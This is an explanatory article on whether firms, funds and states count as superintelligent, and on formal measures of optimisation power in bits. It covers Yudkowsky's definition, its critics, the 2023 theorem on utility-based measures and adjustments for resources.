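# Whether firms, funds and other collectives are superintelligences, and how to measure their optimisation power

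## The argument that large organisations are already superintelligent

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. A chess program that beats every human player does not qualify, because it can do nothing else. Most writing about superintelligence concerns future computer systems, but a smaller literature, much of it essays and forum posts, holds that something similar already exists in large organisations. Companies are the usual example, though some writers include governments and other bodies. All of these are *collectives*, meaning groups of people or machines whose joint results are treated as those of one system.

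The observation behind the claim is hard to dispute. No single person could design every part of a smartphone, build a hundred million of them and get them into shops on five continents. A large company does this every year. With two premises one can get from there to the conclusion:

1. A large firm steers the world towards its goals far more effectively than any individual human does.
2. Whatever steers the world towards its goals far more effectively than any human is superintelligent.
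3. Therefore large firms are superintelligent.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Premise 1 assumes that a firm has goals. Premise 2 treats effectiveness as a sign of intelligence, though money and manpower might explain it just as well. It also omits the breadth requirement in Bostrom's definition.

### History of the idea

Bostrom (1998) rejected the idea that large organisations are superintelligent in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, which defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He counted social skills and wisdom among these fields, as well as creative work in science. He granted that companies and the scientific community do things no individual can, but he excluded them because they are not intellects and because they do much worse than one human brain in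 many fields. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community".

Bostrom gives no argument for the first reason, and it is hard to reconcile with the rest of his definition. He leaves open what a superintelligence consists of and explicitly allows an ensemble of networked computers. Having many separate parts therefore can't disqualify a company, so his case for excluding companies depends on the second reason.

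Bach put forward the opposite view in a 2010 paper. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, summarises it as the claim that corporations, government bodies, churches and universities are intelligent agents more powerful than individual humans. Bach concluded that artificial general intelligence, a machine with the range of abilities a human has, would only give organisations more of the kind of power they already have. Sotala was unconvinced. He pointed out that adding people lets an organisation do more things at once but doesn't speed up any single line of thought, and that an organisation cannot redesign its members' minds as a digital mind might redesign its own.

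Also in 2010, the science-fiction writer Charles Stross published an essay on why voters feel powerless. According to *Marx's Theory of Alien Nation* (Frase, 2010), he argued that corporations had captured the political process, and that a corporation is a "hive organism" without human priorities. Seven years later, in *Dude, you broke the Future!*, a talk to a hackers' congress in Leipzig, Stross called corporations "very old, very slow" AIs and dated their invention to between 1553 and 1844. This version caught on. Boing Boing (2017) reported the talk and added that its own reporter and the writer Ted Chiang also thought of corporations as slow AIs.

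These essayists claim less than people tend to remember. In the same talk, Stross dismissed the idea of a coming leap to superhuman machine intelligence. By a slow AI he meant a machine that pursues a goal without regard to anything else. In the passages Boucher quotes, Chiang's 2017 essay is about the psychology of technology entrepreneurs, who imagine the end of the world as unchecked capitalism "disguised as a superintelligent AI". That could be true however intelligent firms are. Edge's *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords* describes corporations as nonhuman autonomous entities that already have legal rights, but it treats superintelligent machines as still to come and predicts that governments rather than corporations will probably operate the first ones.

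The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers supports something like premise 1 but would deny the conclusion. In *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures* (2012), he argues that corporations are intelligent agents with which humans share the planet. He also says that they have no imagination, and that an individual human is far better than they are at designing something new.

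The full argument appears only on LessWrong, a discussion forum on rationality and AI. *The UFAI among us* ("unfriendly AI") asserts, without giving reasons, that corporations have more intellectual capacity than a person. *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity*, a post by the user sbenthall, gives reasons. It argues that economists model organisations as having preferences, that organisations have a great deal of "optimization power", and that many of them are therefore more intelligent than a human and actively work to increase their intelligence.

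### Firms, funds, markets and states

Premise 1 is about firms, and it gets more or less plausible as one moves to other collectives.

A firm is a group of people under one authority. At Apple, employees take instructions from managers, the managers answer to a chief executive, and the board can dismiss the chief executive. A fund is a pool of capital under one mandate. Norway's Government Pension Fund Global invests the country's oil revenue under the finance ministry's rules, and several hundred staff manage well over a trillion dollars. Because funds have so much capital per person, they are poor examples of the intelligence of crowds but useful for studying what capital can achieve without it.

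A market has no common authority. In the world market for crude oil, producers, refiners and speculators each pursue their own ends, and together they produce a price that none of them chose. One can describe this outcome as if somebody had aimed at it, but whose aim it would be is much less clear than in Apple's case.

A state has authority over everyone in a territory, including the authority to decide what other collectives can exist. Stross recounts that founding a company in the United Kingdom took a royal charter or an act of Parliament until 1844, when Parliament passed the Joint Stock Companies Act and anyone could register one for a fee. Edge makes the general point that governments write their own laws, while corporations mostly obey laws written by others.

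Kuipers groups firms, governments, unions, churches and charities together as "corporate entities" because each can legally own property, make contracts, sue, stand trial and be punished. Markets don't meet this criterion, since they can't be sued.

### Does a firm have goals?

Kuipers begins his case for corporate agency with a standard AI textbook, which defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. Meeting this definition is weak evidence, because a thermostat meets it too. His other evidence is stronger. A corporation stores knowledge in its files and its members' skills, and it has procedures for checking proposed decisions against its goals before anyone acts on them. In 1985 Apple fired its founder, Steve Jobs, and Kuipers argues that this could not have happened if Apple and Jobs were a single agent.

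The Jobs case shows that a firm can act against the wishes of its most prominent member. It does not necessarily show that Apple had a goal of its own, because a faction of managers who wanted Jobs gone would have produced the same event. Anticipating this objection, Kuipers accepts that the firing was a political process among managers, but replies that corporations decide through such processes, much as competition among neurons determines what a brain does.

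The economist Paul Krugman offered a rival reading in his answer to Stross's 2010 essay. Futurismic's *Aliens among us* (2010) quotes him on the financial crisis, where he saw greedy individuals rather than hive minds at work in Lehman Brothers, AIG and Anglo Irish Bank. They used the corporate form to enrich themselves and often brought the corporation down. In those cases, individuals steered the firm quite effectively, but for their own benefit rather than the firm's. Sotala, drawing on the economist Mancur Olson, lists the takeover of original goals by small internal groups among the largest weaknesses of organisations in general. Whether Premise 1 holds therefore probably varies from firm to firm. It looks reasonable for a company whose procedures hold its managers to a stable aim, and poor for Lehman in 2008.

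Even if a firm has a goal, someone still has to specify it. This requires at least a **preference ordering**, which ranks outcomes from worse to better without measuring how much better each is than the next. Without a preference ordering, the claim that a firm got what it wanted has no content.

Writers on the subject propose several preference orderings for firms. Stross distinguishes a firm's overt goal, such as making electric cars or selling life insurance, from the implicit goal of bringing in revenue, which all firms share. In *Dodge v. Ford* (1919), the Michigan Supreme Court held that a business corporation exists primarily for the profit of its stockholders. Kuipers reads later law as allowing directors to weigh the interests of employees, customers and the community, provided they can justify this by long-term value to shareholders. He also thinks that selection among firms gives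 the survivors a drive to keep existing.

Shareholder value and survival can rank the same outcome in opposite ways. If a rival offers shareholders twice the market price for their shares and plans to dissolve the company afterwards, the sale is close to the best possible outcome for shareholder value and the worst for survival. The choice of goal therefore directly affects premise 1. By Stross's figures, the typical corporation in the S&P 500 index of large American companies had a lifespan of 60 years in the 1950s and has one of under 20 today, largely because corporations acquire one another. The typical large American firm is therefore worse at surviving than the typical American, although many of the firms that disappeared succeeded if their goal was return to shareholders.

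For some purposes a ranking is too little. A **utility function** attaches a number to each outcome, and the sizes of the gaps between the numbers carry information too, so that one can compare gambles. Take three outcomes for a company: bankruptcy, steady profit and domination of its industry. Two boards may agree on the order and still differ in this way:

| | Bankruptcy | Steady profit | Domination | Even gamble on bankruptcy or domination |
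|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious board | 0 | 9 | 10 | 5 |
| Bold board | 0 | 2 | 10 | 5 |

The value of the gamble is the average of its two outcomes, each weighted by its probability of one half. The cautious board keeps its steady profit, since 9 is more than 5. The bold board gambles, since 5 is more than 2. Their preference orderings over the three certain outcomes are identical, and only the utility functions reveal the difference. (The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as with temperature scales. Doubling every number in a row would change no decision.)

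### Is it general enough?

A firm could have clear goals and reach them superbly, yet still not meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence because its abilities are too narrow. Luke Muehlhauser, who led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the early 2010s, made this objection in a conversation quoted in sbenthall's post. He argued that some organisations beat the median human at particular things, such as digging oil wells, but none is as good as humans at everything humans do, from composing novels to proving theorems. Their members' brains must also fit into skulls, whereas an AI could fill a warehouse.

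Sbenthall replies that we should judge an entity only by the skills relevant to its own goals, so an oil company's failure to write music does not matter. But by that rule the chess program is fully general, because its only purpose is chess, so the breadth condition would exclude nothing. A better reply is that a rich firm can hire a composer, but the firm would then compose about as well as that composer, and the definition requires performance that *greatly exceeds* the human level.

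The reply about skulls is stronger. Sbenthall counts an organisation's information technology as part of the organisation, and many organisations also own the warehouse full of computers. A firm defined this way has whatever abilities its machines have. But the case for calling it superintelligent may then depend on the machines, when the argument was supposed to work for organisations as such.

A weaker claim avoids most of this trouble. *Are corporations superintelligent?* argues that corporations are superintelligent "only in a limited sense". It places them nearest to collective superintelligence, one of three forms that Bostrom distinguishes in his book, but notes that he reserves the term for systems much more powerful than any present human group.

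### Intelligence or resources?

Premise 2 also relies on an inference from what a system achieves to how intelligent it is. Sotala distinguishes intelligence, which he takes to be the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments and to rest on mental faculties, from *optimisation power*. He uses the latter term for the broader ability to achieve one's goals, which also depends on allies and resources. For example, an unintelligent person who inherits a billion dollars can achieve many things that a brilliant person with no money cannot.

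Firms have plenty of the non-mental ingredients. Kuipers mentions that a corporation, unlike a person, has no bounded lifespan, so compound interest can work for it over many decades. A sum that grows at 5 per cent a year is about 130 times as large after a century, and nobody needs to have a clever idea along the way. One commenter under sbenthall's post objected that organisations suffer from severe diminishing returns, and the next comment was that they rule the world anyway. Both may well be right. Even if each additional employee adds less thought than the last, an organisation with a hundred thousand employees and a century of accumulated capital can dominate its surroundings with rather mediocre thinking.

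Premise 2 could still be true of some firms, but anyone who uses it has to show how much of a firm's success remains after accounting for its resources. That requires a unit for measuring success, which the phrase "far more effectively" does not supply.

Writers on optimisation power measure it in **bits**. A result with a probability of 1 in N is worth the base-2 logarithm of N in bits, which is how many 2s must be multiplied together to reach N. Three heads in a row have a probability of 1 in 8, and 2 × 2 × 2 is 8, so they are worth 3 bits. Ten heads in a row have a probability of 1 in 1,024, or 10 bits, and twenty have a probability of roughly one in a million, or 20 bits. Each further bit halves the probability, so a result worth 20 bits is about a thousand times less likely than one worth 10.

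Strictly defined, optimisation power is the improbability, in bits, of getting a result at least as good as the actual one without any optimisation. Judging which results are at least as good requires only a preference ordering, not a utility function, which is even harder to establish for a firm. But a company that reaches a 20-bit result by insight gets the same score as one that reaches it by spending fifty times as much.

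## Optimisation power measured in bits

This definition comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He sketched it in 2008 in *Optimization* and refined it a few weeks later in *Measuring Optimization Power*. To apply it one also needs a **baseline**, which is the probability distribution over outcomes that one assumes to hold without the optimiser. One adds up the baseline probabilities of all outcomes at least as good as the actual one and converts the sum into bits:

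> optimisation power = −log₂(baseline probability of doing at least this well)

The sum includes the better outcomes because exact outcomes are nearly always improbable. A shuffled pack of cards, for example, is in an order that had a probability of about 1 in 8 × 10⁶⁷. If the measure counted only the exact order, a random shuffle would score about 226 bits despite achieving nothing.

Yudkowsky's first version of the measure counted possible states. A Toyota Corolla consists of roughly 10²⁹ atoms, and almost no arrangements of those atoms would make a vehicle of any kind. The Corolla's designers therefore hit a tiny target, even though better cars are possible. Yudkowsky conceded that nobody can calculate the exact figure outside small, formal domains, and offered the definition as an ideal for rougher measures to approximate.

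The score is worthless if one picks the preference ordering after seeing the outcome. If someone tosses a coin thirty times and then supposes that some mind wanted exactly the resulting sequence, that mind scores 30 bits of optimisation power. Yudkowsky therefore allows attributing a goal to something only if stating the goal, and the power behind it, shortens the complete description of events. Stating which sequence the mind wanted takes 30 bits, the same as listing the tosses, so this goal fails the test. "This program plays to win at chess" is a short statement that helps predict the result of every game the program plays. The same test applies to firms, because anyone who defines a firm's goal as whatever the firm ended up doing will conclude that the firm is extremely powerful.

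### Eight equally likely states

Stuart Armstrong, who examined the definition in a series of posts in 2012, illustrated it with a system that ranks eight equally likely states. The scores work out as follows:

| State reached | States at least as good | Baseline probability | Score in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 1/8 | 3 |
| Second best | 2 | 1/4 | 2 |
| Third best | 3 | 3/8 | 1.4 |
| Fourth best | 4 | 1/2 | 1 |
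| Fifth best | 5 | 5/8 | 0.7 |
| Worst | 8 | 1 | 0 |

No score is negative, so a process that landed in one of the eight states at random would still average about 1.1 bits. A commenter under *Measuring Optimization Power* pointed out that even a fairly high score can be evidence against the presence of an optimiser. If any optimiser we might meet would score at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result suggests that no optimiser was at work, even though chance alone would produce a result that good less than once in a thousand tries. To use bits as evidence, we also need to know how likely the result would be if an optimiser were at work.

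Bits are convenient because they add across independent problems. If a system hits a target with probability 1/4 in one problem (2 bits) and 1/8 in another (3 bits), the joint target has probability 1/32, which is 5 bits. The bits add this way only if "at least as good" means at least as good on both problems. Suppose a system reaches the second-best state in each of two copies of the eight-state problem, with values from 0 to 7. Of the 64 combinations, four are at least as good on both problems, so the total is 4 bits. If only the sum of the two values matters, six combinations are at least as good and the total drops to 3.4 bits.

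Because bits add, repeated easy successes also produce a large total. A machine that always solves an eight-state puzzle scores 3 bits each time, so after a thousand puzzles it has 3,000 bits without becoming any cleverer. Yudkowsky noticed the same thing about Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Its programmers wrote it once, while the program has to optimise every game separately. A phone maker that ships a hundred million identical handsets likewise scores a hundred million times as many bits as it would for one, if the baseline treats the handsets as independent.

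### The size of the outcome space

Suppose a system that prefers smaller numbers has to print a whole number, zero or greater, and it prints 0. If the printer has room for ten digits, there are 10¹⁰ possible outcomes and the score is about 33 bits. If it has room for twenty, the score is about 66 bits, even though the output is the same. Armstrong credited this objection to Tim Tyler, a persistent critic of the measure, who also complained that many real search spaces have no definite size.

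A more realistic baseline partly answers this. The printer example relies on the counting version of the definition, in which every outcome is equally likely. With a more realistic baseline, an extra bad outcome raises the score only if it would have had some probability without the optimiser. If an uninstructed printer would print 0 half the time, then printing 0 is worth 1 bit however many digits fit on the page. But the score then depends on getting the baseline right.

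Coarse goals, by contrast, keep the score low. One commenter imagined an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin should not land heads. It can't score more than about 1 bit, even if it vaporises the coin and encloses a star to power a search for any remaining trace. By the same arithmetic, if nine in ten firms would stay solvent for a year anyway, a firm whose only goal is to stay solvent that year can't score more than about 0.15 bits, however good its managers are.

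### Easy problems with high scores

In a comment on *Measuring Optimization Power*, someone named Toby posed a puzzle about two tasks that each require an output of ten million bits. The first task requires all the bits to be the same, while the second requires them to form an MP3 file of a pleasant song.

Only two outputs solve the first task, all zeros and all ones, so a solution scores 9,999,999 bits. Vastly more outputs are pleasant songs, so a song scores less, even though writing one takes a composer and the first task takes only a few lines of code. If there were 2 to the power of a million pleasant songs, for example, each would score nine million bits.

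Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy only because we see the short program at once and don't notice the effort of inventing it. A mind unable to see the pattern might labour over every bit, and might also find it very easy to sing MP3s. For someone who could only submit random guesses to a black box, the first task would be harder. He concluded that impressiveness is a complicated notion that should be built from the simpler notion of optimisation. He added that it is more natural to speak of optimisation when describing performance across many problems, since for a single problem "this is the goal" may be no shorter than "this is the output".

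This reply is consistent, but it means that bits measure how rare a result is, not how hard it was for a particular thinker to find, and the argument about firms needs something closer to the second. A commenter under Armstrong's *How to measure optimisation power* gave an example of two tasks that can be set up to have the same chance of success by guessing. One is to find the number that must be added to *x* to give *z*, which is subtraction. The other is to find values that make a long logical formula true, which no known method does quickly for every formula. A pocket calculator and a machine that could solve any such formula would get the same score.

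Tyler objected that exhaustive search, which tries every possibility and requires no insight, gets the highest score. Armstrong answered that the measure is based on results, so a system that runs out of time before its search finishes scores nothing. That is right for a particular machine with a particular deadline, but a machine with enough time still gets the full score through exhaustive search. For questions about intelligence, Yudkowsky himself suggested dividing the bits by the resources used.

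### Small improvements and gambles

Armstrong also objected in *How to measure optimisation power* that bits don't measure how *good* a solution is. An AI's solution might be ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better, in which case nobody need fear the AI. One commenter thought the measure should work this way, because some problems leave little room for improvement. If half of all solutions to a problem are worth at least 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1, 100 extra bits can't achieve much. This seems fair, but it means we can't compare the benefits of two results by comparing their bits.

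A more serious problem is that averaging the scores of a gamble's outcomes can't be the right way to score the gamble. Suppose the eight states have values from 0 to 7, and a system tosses a coin between the best (3 bits) and the fourth best (1 bit). The average is 2 bits, the same as for the second-best state with certainty. Raising the best state's value from 7 to ten trillion doesn't change the ranking, so every score stays the same, but the coin toss is now worth about five trillion and the second-best state is still worth 6. If the second-best state's value then rises to one less than ten trillion, that state still scores 2 bits but is worth about twice as much as the coin toss.

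Armstrong tried treating every gamble as a separate outcome. There are infinitely many gambles, so if the baseline probability is spread evenly over them, the gamble that gives the best state with certainty has probability zero and therefore an infinite score.

Yudkowsky anticipated the problem in both of his posts. An observer who knows a system's utility function can score its plan instead of its result, by asking what fraction of all possible plans have an expected utility (the probability-weighted average) at least as high. This works, but it requires a baseline over plans and the observer's own estimates of what each plan would lead to. An observer who knows less than the system will underestimate it. Yudkowsky thought the main sign of this would be that the system keeps doing better, on average, than the observer expected from its plans.

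### The world without the optimiser

The baseline is meant to give the probability of a result "in the absence of optimization", in Yudkowsky's phrase. That could mean a world in which nothing optimises. Compared with random arrangements of atoms, a smartphone and a wooden cart both score extremely high, as does anything else a competent person makes. The phrase could also mean the actual world without one particular optimiser. For a phone company, that world would still contain its rivals. Yudkowsky also describes people taking ordinary human competence as the baseline, so that they are impressed only by what would take them some effort. He suspects this is why many people said there had been no progress in AI.

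Armstrong found a logical difficulty in comparing outcomes with and without a single system. A complete description of an outcome includes whether the system exists. When we say that a system brought about the second-best of eight states, and that this state had a probability of 1/8 without the system, we are treating two different worlds as the same state, so we have to decide which differences between them to ignore. This is fairly easy for a small device, but if a system has reshaped much of its surroundings, the two worlds have little in common.

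Removing the system from our predictions isn't simple either. Suppose a friend is driving you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can't predict the turns, but you can predict that you will arrive. A natural baseline is a car that turns at random at each junction, but your actual beliefs don't give you that baseline, because whichever turns you imagine, you expect your friend to get you there. To construct it, you have to forget that the driver is competent and keep everything else you believe, so you must already know which part of the world is doing the optimising.

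The result also depends on who is measuring. If the owner of a tidying robot thinks there is one chance in 2,048 that the room would be tidy without it, a tidy room scores 11 bits. A flatmate who expected to clean up with a probability of one half would score it at 1 bit. The score measures how surprising a tidy room would be in a world without the robot, so it rises as the owner becomes more certain that the room would have stayed untidy. Some critics have worried that an observer who knew everything would never see any optimisation, since nothing would surprise them, but this mistakes which world the surprise is relative to. An experiment can replace the owner's beliefs if the same untidy room is prepared twice and the robot is put in only one of them, though nobody can do this with an oil company.

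### Attempts to use utility functions

mattmacdermott (2023), in *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, asked whether one could do for optimisation what Claude Shannon did for information, which people can now measure in bits in any context. The aim was to keep a consistent scale while taking account of how much better one outcome is than another.

Most attempts to measure optimisation power with a utility function fail because the function's unit and zero point are arbitrary. In 2012 Alex Altair tentatively proposed dividing the rate at which expected utility rises by its current size. Applied to a single step, this gives a rise from 10 to 20 a score of 1. Adding 90 to every utility changes no decision, but the same rise then goes from 100 to 110 and scores 0.1.

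One way round this is to count utility upwards from the worst possible outcome. The score is then the negative logarithm of the share of the baseline's expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the actual one. Rescaling the utilities or adding a constant to them does not change the score. With eight equally likely states valued from 0 to 7, the best state supplies 7 of the 28 units, so it scores 2 bits. But if a ninth state is added with a value of −1,000 and no chance of occurring, utility is counted from −1,000. The best state then supplies 1,007 of 8,028 units, and its score rises to just under 3 bits. A made-up terrible outcome therefore pushes the score up towards Yudkowsky's, where the sizes of the utilities no longer matter, although mattmacdermott wrote that it can push the score arbitrarily low. An outcome that cannot happen should not affect the score in either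 direction.

John Wentworth had suggested another approach in 2021, based on description length. One can turn any utility function into a probability distribution by giving each outcome a probability proportional to 2 raised to the power of its utility. In an efficient code for that distribution, more probable outcomes get shorter descriptions, and each extra unit of utility shortens the description by one bit. A system that maximises expected utility therefore minimises the expected length of the world's description in this code. The equivalence is exact, but it doesn't provide a natural unit, because each bit is a unit of utility and the scale of utility is arbitrary. Moving from the fourth-best of the eight states to the best saves 3 bits when the utilities run from 0 to 7, and 6 bits if one doubles them all.

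### What the 2023 theorem proves

In August 2023 the same writer, Matt MacDermott, and a co-author listed what they wanted from a measure. It should take a baseline, the distribution of outcomes that an action leads to, and a utility function, and give a number for the action. They had seven requirements:

1. Small changes in any of the inputs make only small changes in the score.
2. Multiplying all utilities by the same positive number changes nothing.
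3. Adding the same constant to all utilities changes nothing.
4. An action that leaves expected utility at its baseline level scores zero.
5. An action with higher expected utility always scores higher.
6. A random choice between two actions scores the average of their scores, weighted by the probability of each.
7. The measure is "interesting and not weird".

Yudkowsky's measure, averaged over the possible results of an action, violates three of these. It jumps when a slightly worse outcome becomes exactly as good as the actual one, because that outcome then counts as part of the target. It gives random results a positive score, as in the example with eight states. And it can give a worse action a higher score. With three equally likely outcomes of utility 0, 3 and 4, getting the middle one for certain scores 0.58 bits, while a coin toss between the worst and the best averages 0.79 bits,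 although its expected utility is 2 rather than 3.

The theorem is that a measure satisfies the first six requirements if and only if an action's score is its expected utility, calculated with a version of the original utility function that averages zero under the baseline. This version must be the original multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant, and it must depend continuously on the baseline and the preferences.

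The proof starts from the requirement that a mixture's score is the average of the scores of its parts. It follows that each outcome has its own score, and an action's score is the average over its outcomes. Because higher expected utility always scores higher, these outcome scores rank all gambles exactly as the original utilities do. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that two utility functions that rank all gambles alike can differ only in their unit and zero point. The requirement about unchanged expected utility then fixes the zero point.

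The first six requirements can be satisfied together, so calling this an impossibility result, as some people do, overstates it a little. One way is to divide the gain in expected utility by the gap between the best and worst possible outcomes, which gives the best of the eight states a score of (7 − 3.5)/7, or 0.5. But this measure is only expected utility on a new scale, and it is oddly sensitive to the worst possible outcome. Adding a made-up ninth state at −1,000 reduces the 0.5 to about 0.003. The theorem leaves open whether some other choice of scale would satisfy the seventh requirement, which is informal. MacDermott and his co-author took the theorem as fairly strong evidence that none would.

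(There is a strict contradiction if one includes a system that is indifferent between all outcomes. Shrink any utility function gradually towards indifference. By the second requirement the score stays the same throughout, and by the first and fourth it has to approach zero. Every score would then be zero, which the fifth forbids. The theorem only makes sense with total indifference left out.)

### Garrabrant's proposal

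Scott Garrabrant suggested giving up the averaging requirement. His idea starts from how much an action disturbs the baseline, for better or worse. One can measure this disturbance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard quantity for how far one probability distribution is from another. The divergence of q from the baseline p is the sum over all outcomes of p(x) log₂(p(x)/q(x)). An action's optimisation power is then the smallest disturbance that would have achieved at least the same expected utility.

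An advantage of this measure is that a large organisation that greatly disrupts its surroundings, and gets a result that a small change would have produced, receives credit only for the small change. If an action lowers expected utility, its score is negative and equal in size to the smallest disturbance that would restore the original level.

The proposal satisfies the other five formal requirements, again with indifference left out, but it no longer gives scores to individual outcomes. Suppose a room has an even chance of being tidy, and a robot raises this to 7/8, for a score of 0.60 bits. Tossing a coin to decide whether to use the robot gives a chance of 11/16, which scores 0.11 bits rather than 0.30, half the robot's score. One could score a company's strategy this way, but not a single product launch after the fact.

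MacDermott and his co-author found the proposal interesting and not obviously weird, but it has two faults when the divergence is taken in the order they wrote it. Reaching the best of the eight states for certain gets an infinite score. And if an impossible but fantastically good outcome is added to the list, a tiny shift of probability towards it would match almost any achievement, so every real achievement scores close to zero. Taking the divergence in the opposite order, from the new distribution to the baseline, fixes both faults and gives the best of the eight states its familiar 3 bits. They did say that other notions of disturbance were possible.

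### From results to behaviour

A later paper, *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), instead measures how well a system's decisions can be predicted by assuming it is pursuing a given goal, compared with assuming it decides at random. For each achievable level of success at that goal, MacDermott and colleagues find the most random behaviour that would reach it. They then pick whichever of these behaviours best predicts what the system does, and the score is how much better it predicts than random guessing.

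Their running example is a mouse with cheese either to its left or to its right. Their measure uses natural logarithms, so a mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, or 1 bit. One that does so 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19, or 0.28 bits. Random movement scores zero, and so does any behaviour that cannot affect the goal. Rescaling the utilities does not change the score. The maximum score rises with the number of decisions the system makes and the number of options it has each time.

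These are good properties, but the measure doesn't show how much a system achieves. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores as high as one that always finds it, since its behaviour is just as predictable from the goal. The researchers note that one could give such scores a minus sign. They tested the measure only on a small simulated grid, where the score for the true goal fell as they made that goal easier to reach. The score also depends on which variables one chooses to look at, so a low score may only mean that one has chosen the wrong ones.

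The main obstacle to measuring firms this way is that the necessary experiments can't be run on them. MacDermott and colleagues point out that they can't compute the score from observations alone, because they must run different behaviours in the same environment and see what happens. This takes a few lines of code for a simulated mouse, but for Apple it would mean rerunning the smartphone market under managers who made their decisions at random.

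## How to take resources into account

An idiot king has more optimisation power than a brilliant peasant under the definition in bits. The king can get a palace by asking for one, while the peasant struggles to mend her roof. Armstrong accepted this consequence in one of his 2012 posts because he wanted to know how powerful a system is in its actual circumstances. A crude search program spread across the internet would also score higher than a much better program running on Colossus, a British codebreaking computer of the 1940s.

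In the discussion under *How to measure optimisation power*, Armstrong explained that the score makes sense if it is applied to a whole system, which for a program includes the code, the hardware and the available power. The king's score therefore belongs to the king together with his ministers, soldiers and treasury. This combined score is the one that matters to the kingdom's neighbours. But someone who infers a large firm's intelligence from its achievements needs to know whether the firm resembles the king or the peasant, which can't be determined from a score in bits.

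### Dividing by the resources used

Yudkowsky argued in *Optimization* that intelligence is *efficient* optimisation, so the bits should be divided by the resources used. He was responding to a senior AI researcher who had suggested measuring an AI system's intelligence by its memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth. The suggestion reminded him of the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's complaint that people count lines of code as something produced, when they are something spent. Headcount and payroll also measure the resources a company uses, though people usually cite them as signs of how formidable it is.

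The main case Yudkowsky had in mind was natural selection. It produced the butterfly, which no engineer can yet build, but it took a global ecosystem and billions of years. He thinks that human engineers with 3.85 billion years and 10⁴⁴ experiments would make products far superior to anything in biology. Nobody can test this, but it seems likely, and a measure that ranks evolution above engineers because of the butterfly leaves out the resources evolution used.

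The proposal counts the resources used rather than the resources owned. If someone can solve a problem for five dollars, giving them a million more doesn't make them stupider, because they can still solve it for five.

Inherited knowledge is harder to count. One commenter under *Optimization* observed that the same person would achieve very different things in the early 1900s and today, because of what others have discovered since. With a workshop, the internet and a junkyard, he thought he might build a motor vehicle, but on a desert island he could probably build nothing better than a litter. Yudkowsky agreed that a nuclear power plant requires an economy and a history of science. A second version of his proposal might cover this. *[SEQ RERUN] Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization* summarises it as dividing by the amount of prior optimisation that had to be done on the system. For a modern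 firm, that would include centuries of work on metallurgy, accounting and contract law. Nobody knows how to measure this total, and a lone inventor today draws on most of the same work.

### Hanson's objection

The economist Robin Hanson told Yudkowsky that simply dividing by resources "makes little sense". He recommended a **production function** instead, which gives the greatest output obtainable from each combination of inputs. For a bakery, it would give the greatest number of loaves for each combination of bakers, ovens and flour. Its partial derivatives measure how much output rises when one input rises a little and the others stay fixed. A second baker may nearly double the bakery's output if an oven is idle, but a tenth may add nothing.

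Yudkowsky conceded in his reply, *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), that simply dividing optimisation power by resources used was naive. Suppose one mind produces 40 bits of optimisation with a trillion computing operations, and another produces 80 bits with two trillion. Both produce 40 bits per trillion operations, but he thought the 80-bit mind was probably much better designed.

He was less impressed by partial derivatives, which divide a small change in output by a small change in resources. He asked whether this was really much less naive than dividing total output by total resources. For organisations it is, because loaves per baker can look respectable at a bakery where the tenth baker adds nothing, and only the derivative shows this. The two figures agree at every size only if output is proportional to input.

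Yudkowsky's other doubt is stronger. To use a production function, an economist must know what the output is. This is easy for a bakery, but Yudkowsky wanted to compare minds with different goals and to infer those goals from observation. Bits help because they measure how rare a result is by a system's own ranking, whatever it ranks.

He conceded that his proposal gave an ordering "based on superior performance with the same resources" rather than a quantity, and that he might have to be content with a *partial ordering*, which leaves some pairs unranked. The 40-bit and 80-bit minds had different resources, so ranking them would require running them again with equal amounts.

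Even then there may be no winner. A commenter on the post pointed out that we have no idea how either mind would perform with the other's resources. A human brain might not work at all with half its computing capacity, and ten times the memory might overwhelm it. Similarly, if a family business would beat a multinational when both had 20 employees but lose when both had 20,000, neither ranks above the other. The commenter suggested counting scalability, the ability to make use of extra resources, as part of intelligence. That would favour the multinational, but it is a choice about what to value, and the partial ordering doesn't require it.

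### What 100,000 people can do

The error from dividing an organisation's optimisation power by its resources depends on the task. An **indivisible task** must be solved as a whole, so extra workers only add more attempts. A **separable task** splits into parts that people can solve independently and then combine.

Take an indivisible task first, and suppose that people simply guess. A random guess lands in the best half of all possible results with probability 1/2 and in the best quarter with probability 1/4. In general, its chance of scoring more than *s* bits is 2⁻ˢ. Adding up these chances over all values of *s* gives the average score:

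> average score of one guess = ∫₀^∞ 2⁻ˢ ds = 1/ln 2 ≈ 1.44 bits

(This assumes a very large number of possible results. With only eight, the average was about 1.1.)

Now let N people guess and keep the best result. The chance that all N guesses score more than *s* bits is 2⁻ᴺˢ, so by the same calculation the lowest score averages 1.44/N bits. Each of the other N − 1 guesses has passed that level, and its chance of scoring a further *s* bits beyond it is again 2⁻ˢ. The next score up is therefore higher by 1.44/(N − 1) bits on average, and so on until the gap between the runner-up and the best, which averages the full 1.44 bits. Adding all the gaps gives:

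> average score of the best of N guesses = 1.44 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N) ≈ log₂ N + 0.83 bits

For 100,000 people, the sum in brackets is about 12.1 and the best guess averages 17.4 bits. Doubling the workforce to 200,000 would add one bit.

Suppose the separable task has 100,000 parts and each person solves one part worth 10 bits. Bits add across independent problems, so the finished job is worth a million bits.

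| | Indivisible task (guessing) | Separable task (10 bits per part) |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 1.4 bits | 10 bits |
| 100,000 people | 17.4 bits | 1,000,000 bits |
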